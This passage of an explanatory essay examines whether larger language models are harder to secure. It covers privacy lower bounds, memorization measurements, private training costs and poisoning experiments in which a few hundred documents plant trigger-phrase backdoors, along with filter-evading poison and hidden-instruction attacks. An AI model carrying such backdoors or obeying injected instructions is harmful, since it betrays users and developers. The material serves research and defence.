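This last step compares the squared error with 1, although the proof assumes that the vectors have length √d. For a model with 10¹² parameters, an error of 1 would be a millionth of a vector's length, which is more precision than anyone needs. Dividing by Δ² and taking the square root gives a bound of √d/N on the relative error, so accuracy requires N to be large compared with √d, not d.

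The theorem's source confirms this. Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, prove that for vectors in a ball, the number of people needed is proportional to σ√d/α, where α is the error as a share of the radius. They also give the privacy factor explicitly:

σ(ε, δ) = (0.5√ε + √(2 log(1/δ)))/ε.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this is about 7.3. The table uses these values, allows an error of 10% of the radius, and sets the unspecified constant to 1, so its figures are rough.

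| Parameters | √d | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 32,000 | 2.3 million |
| 10¹² | 1 million | 73 million |
| 10¹³ | 3.2 million | 230 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 2.3 billion |

A company with a popular app could find 230 million users. On the paper's reading, the same model would need far more than ten trillion, over a thousand times the number of people alive. Privacy is still harder to achieve for larger models, because a model ten times as large needs about three times as many people for the same relative error.

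These figures are for a single average, but training requires many. Each average reveals a little more about the data, so the developer has to add more noise at every step. But for convex problems, the added loss over all of training is still proportional to √d/(εN) in the worst case, ignoring the dependence on δ.

Dagan, Jordan and colleagues (2024) state in *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions* that the strictest kind of privacy, with δ = 0, does require a number of people proportional to d itself, so the 2022 conclusion is right for that standard. More data from each person may help. A lower bound in *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (2024) falls with the square root of the number of samples per person, so a hundred times as many samples from each person would lower it tenfold.

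### How a few liars can mislead any average

Theorem 2 concerns poisoning. Suppose that f of the N users are malicious and may submit anything, and that the program doesn't know which ones they are. It has to estimate x̄_H, the average of the N − f honest users' vectors, all of which have length at most Δ. No method M can guarantee that

‖M(x) − x̄_H‖² ≤ f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

for every set of vectors and every possible group of liars.

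The proof uses two situations in which the program receives identical inputs. In an example with 1,000 users, one of whom is a liar, 999 submit −1 and one submits +1.

- In the first situation, the person who submitted +1 is the liar. The honest average is −1.
- In the second, the person who submitted +1 is honest and one of the others is lying. The honest average is then (−998 + 1)/999, or about −0.998.

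The program receives the same 1,000 numbers in both situations, so it must give the same answer. The two correct answers are 0.002 apart, so the program is wrong by 0.001 or more in at least one of them.

In general, N − f users submit a vector of length Δ in one direction and f users submit its opposite. The two honest averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so the error in one situation is at least fΔ/(N − f). (Squaring this gives twice the bound in the theorem. A footnote in the paper allows for the stronger version.)

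The numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the person who submitted +1 is a saboteur or the only speaker of a rare dialect. This is why differences between users, or heterogeneity, are a security problem. If honest users all submitted nearly the same vector, a program could safely ignore any that stood out. When honest users differ, ignoring unusual vectors also excludes people whose contexts the model was supposed to learn about.

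Some differences between users arise only because each supplies too little data. These differences shrink as users supply more, so the deviation due to chance is a thousandth as large for someone who supplies a million items as for someone who supplies one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the remaining differences fundamental heterogeneity. For example, people will disagree about how to complete "vaccines are" no matter how much text they supply. But that disagreement is the same whether the model trained on their text is small or large.

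### The worked example, and what it leaves out

The paper illustrates Theorem 2 with one malicious user in a thousand and a model with 10¹² parameters. If Δ = √d, then Δ² = 10¹², and the squared error is at least

(1/999)² × 10¹² ≈ 10⁶.

(The bound as printed gives half of that.) A squared error of a million means an error of only 1,000, on vectors of length one million. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes.

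| Parameters | Radius Δ | Least squared error | Least error | Error as a share of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10⁶ | 10³ | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10¹² | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10³ | 0.1% |
| 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 0.1% |

The last column stays the same because it is the ratio of liars to honest users. All the vectors in the proof lie along one line, so the argument also works for a model with a single parameter. The dimension matters only if one assumes that the radius grows with it. Developers can also cap the radius by shortening any vector that exceeds a chosen length, and then the bound on the absolute error doesn't grow either.

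Capping and averaging also comes close to the best possible guarantee. Each liar can move the average by at most 2Δ/N, so the error in the example is at most about 0.2% of the radius, which is twice the minimum.

In the paper's simple learning task, the added loss equals the squared error, which is a million in the example. One could therefore argue that the absolute error is what matters. But if honest users' vectors are spread out across the ball, their disagreement alone makes the average loss about 10¹², and the liar increases that by about one millionth.

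### When honest contributions cancel out

An error of 0.1% of the radius could be serious if the honest average were even smaller than that. Kattis and Nikolov point out that a program that ignores the data and always answers zero never has an error larger than the radius. The radius is therefore a lenient standard for the error, and the length of the average would often be a better one.

In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) makes a much stronger argument about size. Hoang, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, acknowledges that the earlier theory left it unclear whether a poisoned large model is any worse than a smaller one. His new argument relies on the fact that two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If honest vectors point in such directions, they mostly cancel out, and only a tiny part of each one pushes the model the right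 way. Poisoners can all push the same way, so their contributions add up.

Hoang proves that when all honest vectors have the same length, their expected average is at most 12/√d times that length. With 10¹² parameters, this is 0.0012%, so an error of 0.1% of the radius would be over eighty times as large as the average it was supposed to estimate. For linear and logistic regression, he shows that poisoners can choose any target model and make training stop there once

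d ≥ 169 × (honest examples / poisoned examples)².

The threshold is 1.7 million parameters with one poisoned example per hundred clean ones, and 169 million with one per thousand. Collecting more data doesn't help if the poisoned share stays the same.

This result supports the premise that size makes poisoning easier, but under conditions that may not apply to language models. The proof covers two defences, one of which is capping and averaging, and assumes that honest data are spread evenly across all directions. It shows that training will stop if it reaches the poisoners' model, but does not show that training will get there. Hoang has no proof for neural networks and expects the threshold to be higher for them.

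### How many directions matter

Hoang's argument and the √d factor in the privacy bound both assume that data vary about equally in all directions. Real data usually vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in the rest, and only a few hundred combinations of a model's trillion parameters may matter for a given task.

Dagan and colleagues work out how much this reduces the cost of privacy. Let s₁, …, s_d be the typical spread of the data in each direction. To estimate an average to within a distance α, the number of people needed is roughly

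(s₁² + … + s_d²)/α² + (s₁ + … + s_d)/(αε),

ignoring logarithms. The second term is the cost of privacy. Suppose that d = 10¹², that ε = 1, and that an error of a tenth of the overall spread is acceptable. If the spread is 1 in every direction, privacy requires about ten million people. If it is 1 in a hundred directions and 10⁻¹² in all the others, about 200 people are enough. The method has to know the spreads in advance, though. If it has to learn them privately from the same data, the formula for that case gives roughly 10,000 people, provided that each of the hundred directions corresponds to a single parameter.

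So Theorem 1's worst case can occur, but it doesn't have to. Whether it occurs for language models is an empirical question, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to answer in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (This is Xuechen Li, not the Bojie Li who measured rare facts.) They wanted to explain why large language models did well in private fine-tuning when theory seemed to predict that larger models would do worse. In private fine-tuning, a developer privately adapts a model already trained on public text to a smaller dataset.

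Their explanation concerns gradients, the vectors that show how to shift the parameters. If we remove the k directions in which gradients are strongest, G_k is the greatest length that any gradient has left. Li and colleagues prove that if G_k falls at least as fast as k^(−c), for some c greater than ½, the error of private training has a bound that doesn't depend on d, the number of parameters. In that case, a larger model can keep the same error bound without weaker privacy, provided that gradients are small in the new directions.

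They then fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They adjusted about seven million of its parameters and recorded the gradients over 2,000 steps. The gradients' strength in the kth strongest direction fell roughly as k^(−0.6), only slightly faster than the theory requires. The model did as well as before when they repeated the training using only the 100 strongest directions, while still adding noise to all seven million parameters. Its accuracy was about 90% with privacy and 92% without.

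The bound that doesn't depend on size falls more slowly with added data than the worst-case bound does. At c = 0.6, it falls as N^(−0.55), so halving it takes about 3.6 times as much data. Halving the worst-case bound takes only twice as much data, but that bound grows with √d.

A single sentiment task is also weak evidence about all contexts. Telling good reviews from bad ones probably takes only a few directions because the model has already learned English. Learning the procedural rules of thousands of local courts might take many, since knowing one court's deadlines doesn't help much with another's. If so, the loss in performance from privacy would no longer be small for the kind of knowledge that may require a large model. Li and colleagues say their experiment doesn't fully confirm the theory's condition, and the theory covers only convex problems.

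El-Mhamdi and colleagues object to private fine-tuning on other grounds. It protects only the data used in the last stage of training, while the original model may have memorized anything in its training text. Studies of private fine-tuning also often protect single records rather than people. If the privacy losses are simply added up, someone who repeats a secret in five emails at ε = 3 has a guarantee of only e¹⁵, a factor of over three million. Li's experiment used ε = 8, which allows a factor of about 3,000 for one record.

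### From averages to trained networks

A large error in the average parameters may not cause a large error in what the model writes. Two networks with very different parameters can behave identically, for instance if one has the same internal units in a different order. Theorem 2 measures the distance between parameters, not the difference in the answers that users care about.

Conversely, a small, well-aimed change in the parameters could make a model recommend one dangerous drug while leaving everything else as it was. The 0.1% in the worked example only limits how far the liars can move one average, so it doesn't show that the model is safe. Training takes thousands of averages, and small shifts in the same direction could add up. How much they add up depends on how the network responds, which the theorems don't cover.

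### A kind of security that needs more parameters

Larger models may be easier to protect against another kind of attack, in which someone slightly changes the input, for example by altering a few pixels, to get a wrong answer. A model resists this if it is smooth, meaning that similar inputs always produce similar outputs. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that smoothness requires many parameters.

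Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each described by q numbers, and let L be the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they show that

L ≥ √(nq/p).

For the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, q is 784, the number of pixels in each image. A model with one parameter per image must have an L of at least about 28. A model needs 784 parameters per image to bring L down to 1.

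The proof relies on the fact that a smooth function of very many variables takes nearly the same value at almost every point. Any particular smooth function therefore has only about an e^(−nq/L²) chance of matching n partly random labels. A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p different functions, so unless p is at least nq/L², probably none of them will fit the labels.

Bubeck and Sellke compare this with earlier experiments on MNIST, where accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. Assuming the images have between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, they predict that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they predict 10 to 100 billion, about a hundred times the size of the robust models of the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

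The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a regular way, a property called isoperimetry, and that the labels contain some noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a version that doesn't need isoperimetry but still assumes noisy labels. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers mixed populations and data in which each item depends on the one before, as words in a sentence do.

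None of this contradicts the 2022 theorems, because a smooth model can still be poisoned or reveal private data. The law gives only a minimum size, and a model above it may not be smooth. But the law does mean that larger models can't be harder to secure against every kind of attack. A developer who shrinks a model to protect its training data may make it easier to fool with altered inputs.

The law probably has little bearing on the size of language models, because it applies only to models that fit their training data more closely than the noise should allow. A language model trained on most of its text only once or twice doesn't fit it that closely on average. The corrected scaling law predicts a loss of 1.88 for even a trillion-parameter model, which is above the 1.82 that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself.

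### Threats outside the theorems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard both theorems as too optimistic about the real world. Differential privacy protects what a person contributes, but other people may write about that person. Parents discuss a child's illness by email, and an employee may leak a company's secrets. Police identified the Golden State Killer through relatives' DNA, even though they had no record of his own. Companies can also weaken the guarantee by collecting data continuously or applying differential privacy to only some of their data.

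Poisoners may be far more common than one in a thousand. The paper notes that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019, and generative AI makes such accounts easier to run. If a third of contributors are malicious, the minimum error in Theorem 2 rises to half the radius. If half are, it equals the radius, so the program might as well ignore the data. Honest users also write hate speech and pass on false rumors, which count in the theorem as legitimate data the model should learn from. The threat may also come from the developer. The paper cites a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in practice.

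These are good reasons to distrust any model trained on unchecked data from millions of people, but they depend on who supplies the data and who runs the training, and hardly on d. A smaller model trained on the same text would be exposed to the same fake accounts and the same relatives who disclose private information, but it could store less of what they wrote. At two to four bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store at most 250 to 500 kilobytes of such information, while one with 10¹³ could store several terabytes.

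## What experiments show about model size and security

Researchers have measured how much training text language models reproduce, because a model with room for terabytes of other people's writing may not reproduce it. Larger models repeat more of their training text, and training with a privacy guarantee works best for small models. But poisoning a model's training data has taken about the same number of documents at every size tested, and larger models are sometimes harder to fool with manipulated inputs.

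### Repeating the training text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and counted the passage as memorized if the model continued it exactly for 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

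A tenfold increase in size raised the share of memorized passages by 19 percentage points, and the four results lay almost exactly on a straight line. These shares overstate memorization across the whole Pile because the sample deliberately included a lot of repeated text. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

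Later studies confirm that larger models memorize more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model memorized less than a three-billion-parameter model trained under the same conditions. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also found that memorization rises steadily with size, but with large differences between model families. OLMo 3 models memorized less than OLMo 2 models of the same size, so developers can reduce memorization without shrinking the model.

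Larger models also memorize more unusual text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that passages that were rare in the training data and followed no obvious pattern made up 4.5% of what a 70-million-parameter model had memorized and 11.3% of what a 12-billion-parameter model had. A model that can retain a rarely mentioned court rule can also retain a stranger's phone number, so some of this privacy risk comes with the knowledge that users want.

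### Repetition, more data and more users

Repeating a passage in the training text increases how much of it a model memorizes, while adding new text has the opposite effect. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model of a given size memorizes a fixed total once it is full, so it retains less of each passage as the collection grows. If that holds at larger sizes, a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, will memorize ten times as much in total but no more of the average passage.

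GPT-Neo rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times in the Pile, but did so much more often when there were hundreds of copies. Developers can therefore reduce memorization by deleting duplicates, although Carlini and colleagues found that some passages with only a few copies were still reproduced. Repetition is also one way to teach a model rare facts, so deleting duplicates has a drawback.

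Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much 14 models had memorized of each of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They tested overlapping passages throughout each book, and counted a passage as memorized if the model had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing the text exactly for 50 tokens. When they tried the method on books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

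By this measure, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorized about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book and nearly all of Orwell's *1984*. The researchers also got it to generate a near-exact copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book. But it had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and less than 2% of most of the 200 books.

Size doesn't fully explain how much a model memorizes. Llama 1, with 65 billion parameters, is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 and was also trained on Books3. At a stricter threshold of one in a hundred, it had memorized 25% of *Harry Potter*, compared with 91% for Llama 3.1. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had memorized slightly more than Llama 3.1 at the strictest threshold, though both had memorized well under 1% of it. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to choices in training.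 Popular books also tend to be copied and quoted often elsewhere on the web, which probably helps explain why models memorize so much of them.

Memorization of a famous novel is therefore weak evidence about memorization of private information, which may appear only once in the training data. But deleting duplicates doesn't protect such information, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large models can memorize something after seeing it once. The paper also cites work in which commercial models recalled much of the same *Harry Potter* book, so the problem isn't limited to open models.

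Leaks also increase with the number of users, even if the model stays the same. If a model completes a memorized passage once in a thousand attempts, a person who types the beginning once probably won't see the rest, but if a million people type it, about a thousand of them will.

### The price of private training

Google used differential privacy throughout the training of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly available model trained this way. The guarantee has ε = 2, which allows each protected item to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about 7.4.

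The privacy guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose writing fills many sequences has much weaker protection. The developers also included some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as a separate item. If the privacy losses add up, a document included seven times has ε = 14, the same setting that gave Apple's users hardly any guarantee.

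Nevertheless, when the developers tested the model for memorization by giving it the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data, it didn't reproduce the rest of any passage, even approximately. Google's other Gemma models all reproduced some training text, though the newer ones did so less often because of changes in their design and training.

The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of two models trained without privacy. Gemma 3 is about the same size but has a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. GPT-2, from 2019, is somewhat larger.

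| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The difference is largest for trivia and smallest for social situations, as one would expect if privacy mainly reduces a model's knowledge of rare facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also compares the factual accuracy of texts the models wrote. VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3.

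Private training also takes much more computation. The more sequences each step averages, the less noise the developers have to add. VaultGemma's training averaged about 518,000 sequences at each of 100,000 steps, so it processed 53 trillion tokens, going through its 13 trillion tokens of text about four times. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × 10⁹ parameters × 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

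Ordinary training of a model of VaultGemma's size, at the standard 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 2,650 times less computation. VaultGemma processed 28 times as many tokens per parameter as even the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which Meta trained far beyond the standard ratio. With the computation used for VaultGemma, a developer could train a model of about 51 billion parameters at the standard ratio without privacy protection.

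In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues worked out how best to divide a computing budget in private training. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, adding different amounts of noise. When the privacy parameter ε was between 1 and 10, the best model was roughly 10 to 50 times smaller than it would have been without privacy.

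With one sequence from each of 100 million people and ε = 1, the improvement from more computation also levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations. The best model at that point had 114 million parameters. DeepSeek V4-Flash took about 25,000 times as much computation to train.

McKenna and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a billion-parameter model well with data from a billion people and ε of about 10. That is one person per parameter, and far more than the 2.3 million people in the earlier calculation for a single private average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because training requires many averages and a billion is the number suggested for a good model, not the minimum that could work. One example is also not enough to establish how the number of people needed grows with model size. If it grew in proportion, a private model with a trillion parameters would need data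 from over a hundred times as many people as are alive.

These experiments support the claim that large models are harder to make private, at least up to a billion parameters. They don't show whether a better method could make private training practical for the much larger models in use today.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on more clean text protects a model from poisoning by diluting the poison. The experiment used 72 models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on about 10 or 40. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever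 its input contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to teach the models the behavior. With 250, models of every size learned it about equally well, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares this result with what we would see if poisoning required a fixed share of the text. It uses the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, and the last row extends the calculation to the 10¹³ parameters of the 2022 argument.

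| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.0000002% | 119 million |

If poisoners needed to control 0.1% of the text, the largest models would be almost impossible to poison. If they need only a constant number of documents, the largest models lose that protection. But the number may not stay constant up to the model size in the last row, which is nearly 800 times larger than any in the experiment.

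The result doesn't show that extra parameters make poisoning easier. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller model sizes also made little difference. The opportunity for poisoning does grow with the training text, because a larger collection includes more pages that a stranger could have written or edited. A small model trained on the same collection would have the same exposure.

The number of parameters may matter because, as Souly and colleagues point out, larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might cancel out the dilution. They cite a 2024 study by Dillon Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. But if dilution is as weak as the halving and doubling suggest, the larger models' faster learning has little to cancel out.

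It makes sense that such a small share was enough, because clean text rarely contains the chosen phrase and so does little to teach the model to respond to it normally.

Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, and a more complicated behavior might take more poisoned documents to teach. But when the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, and the researchers didn't test whether it would last through the full training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

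*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some evidence on whether the effect of poisoning survives later training. The study used poison that favored one of two named entities and tested models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the smallest model preferred the favored entity 74% of the time, up from 55%. The effect was similar at larger sizes before the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. Afterward, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest, so greater size was an advantage here. But the poison was a fixed share of the text, so the study doesn't test whether a constant number of documents would be enough.

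Developers can also filter the training data. A filter could probably catch documents full of gibberish, but subtler poison may get through. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper recommends that developers also inspect the model after training.

### Manipulated inputs

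Someone with no access to the training data can still try to fool a model by altering what it reads. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on models trained for simple classification tasks, such as recognizing spam or judging whether a film review was positive. They measured how often an attack changed a correct answer into a wrong one. The Pythia models they used ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and had all learned from the same collection of text, so the comparison reveals more about the effect of parameters than of data.

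On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results were also mixed for Qwen 2.5 models with 500 million to 14 billion parameters.

Training models to resist attacks helped much more reliably. The researchers repeatedly attacked each model and then trained it on the altered inputs with the correct answers. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same success rate. Models that were harder to fool at the start kept their advantage, but it did not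 grow.

The larger models also kept most of their resistance when the researchers moved the added text from the end of the input to a point near the end, while the smaller models kept less. No model reliably resisted the attack when the text came at the beginning.

For a model of any given size, attackers still had the advantage, because attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues beyond the models they tested. That would reverse the claim about size and security for this kind of attack.

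More recent results don't show a consistent benefit from size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models, which score other models' answers. The model with three billion parameters was generally harder to fool than those with one billion and eight billion, but one type of manipulation worked better as size increased.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions hidden in the text they are given to process. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 42.5% against a 14-billion-parameter one, although the larger model ran in compressed form. They succeeded 27.1% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so model family made a bigger difference than doubling the size.

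*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) makes the opposite case to the 2022 argument, with a theorem and a comparison of 21 models. It reports that models with more capacity tolerate more wrong labels among the examples in a prompt. But a model must first be able to do the task with correct examples, and one three-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a seven-billion-parameter one.

Resistance to hidden instructions matters most for systems that read a lot of outside text, whatever their size. A developer who keeps a model small by letting it look up facts will probably reduce how much it memorizes, but the model will then read more pages written by strangers.
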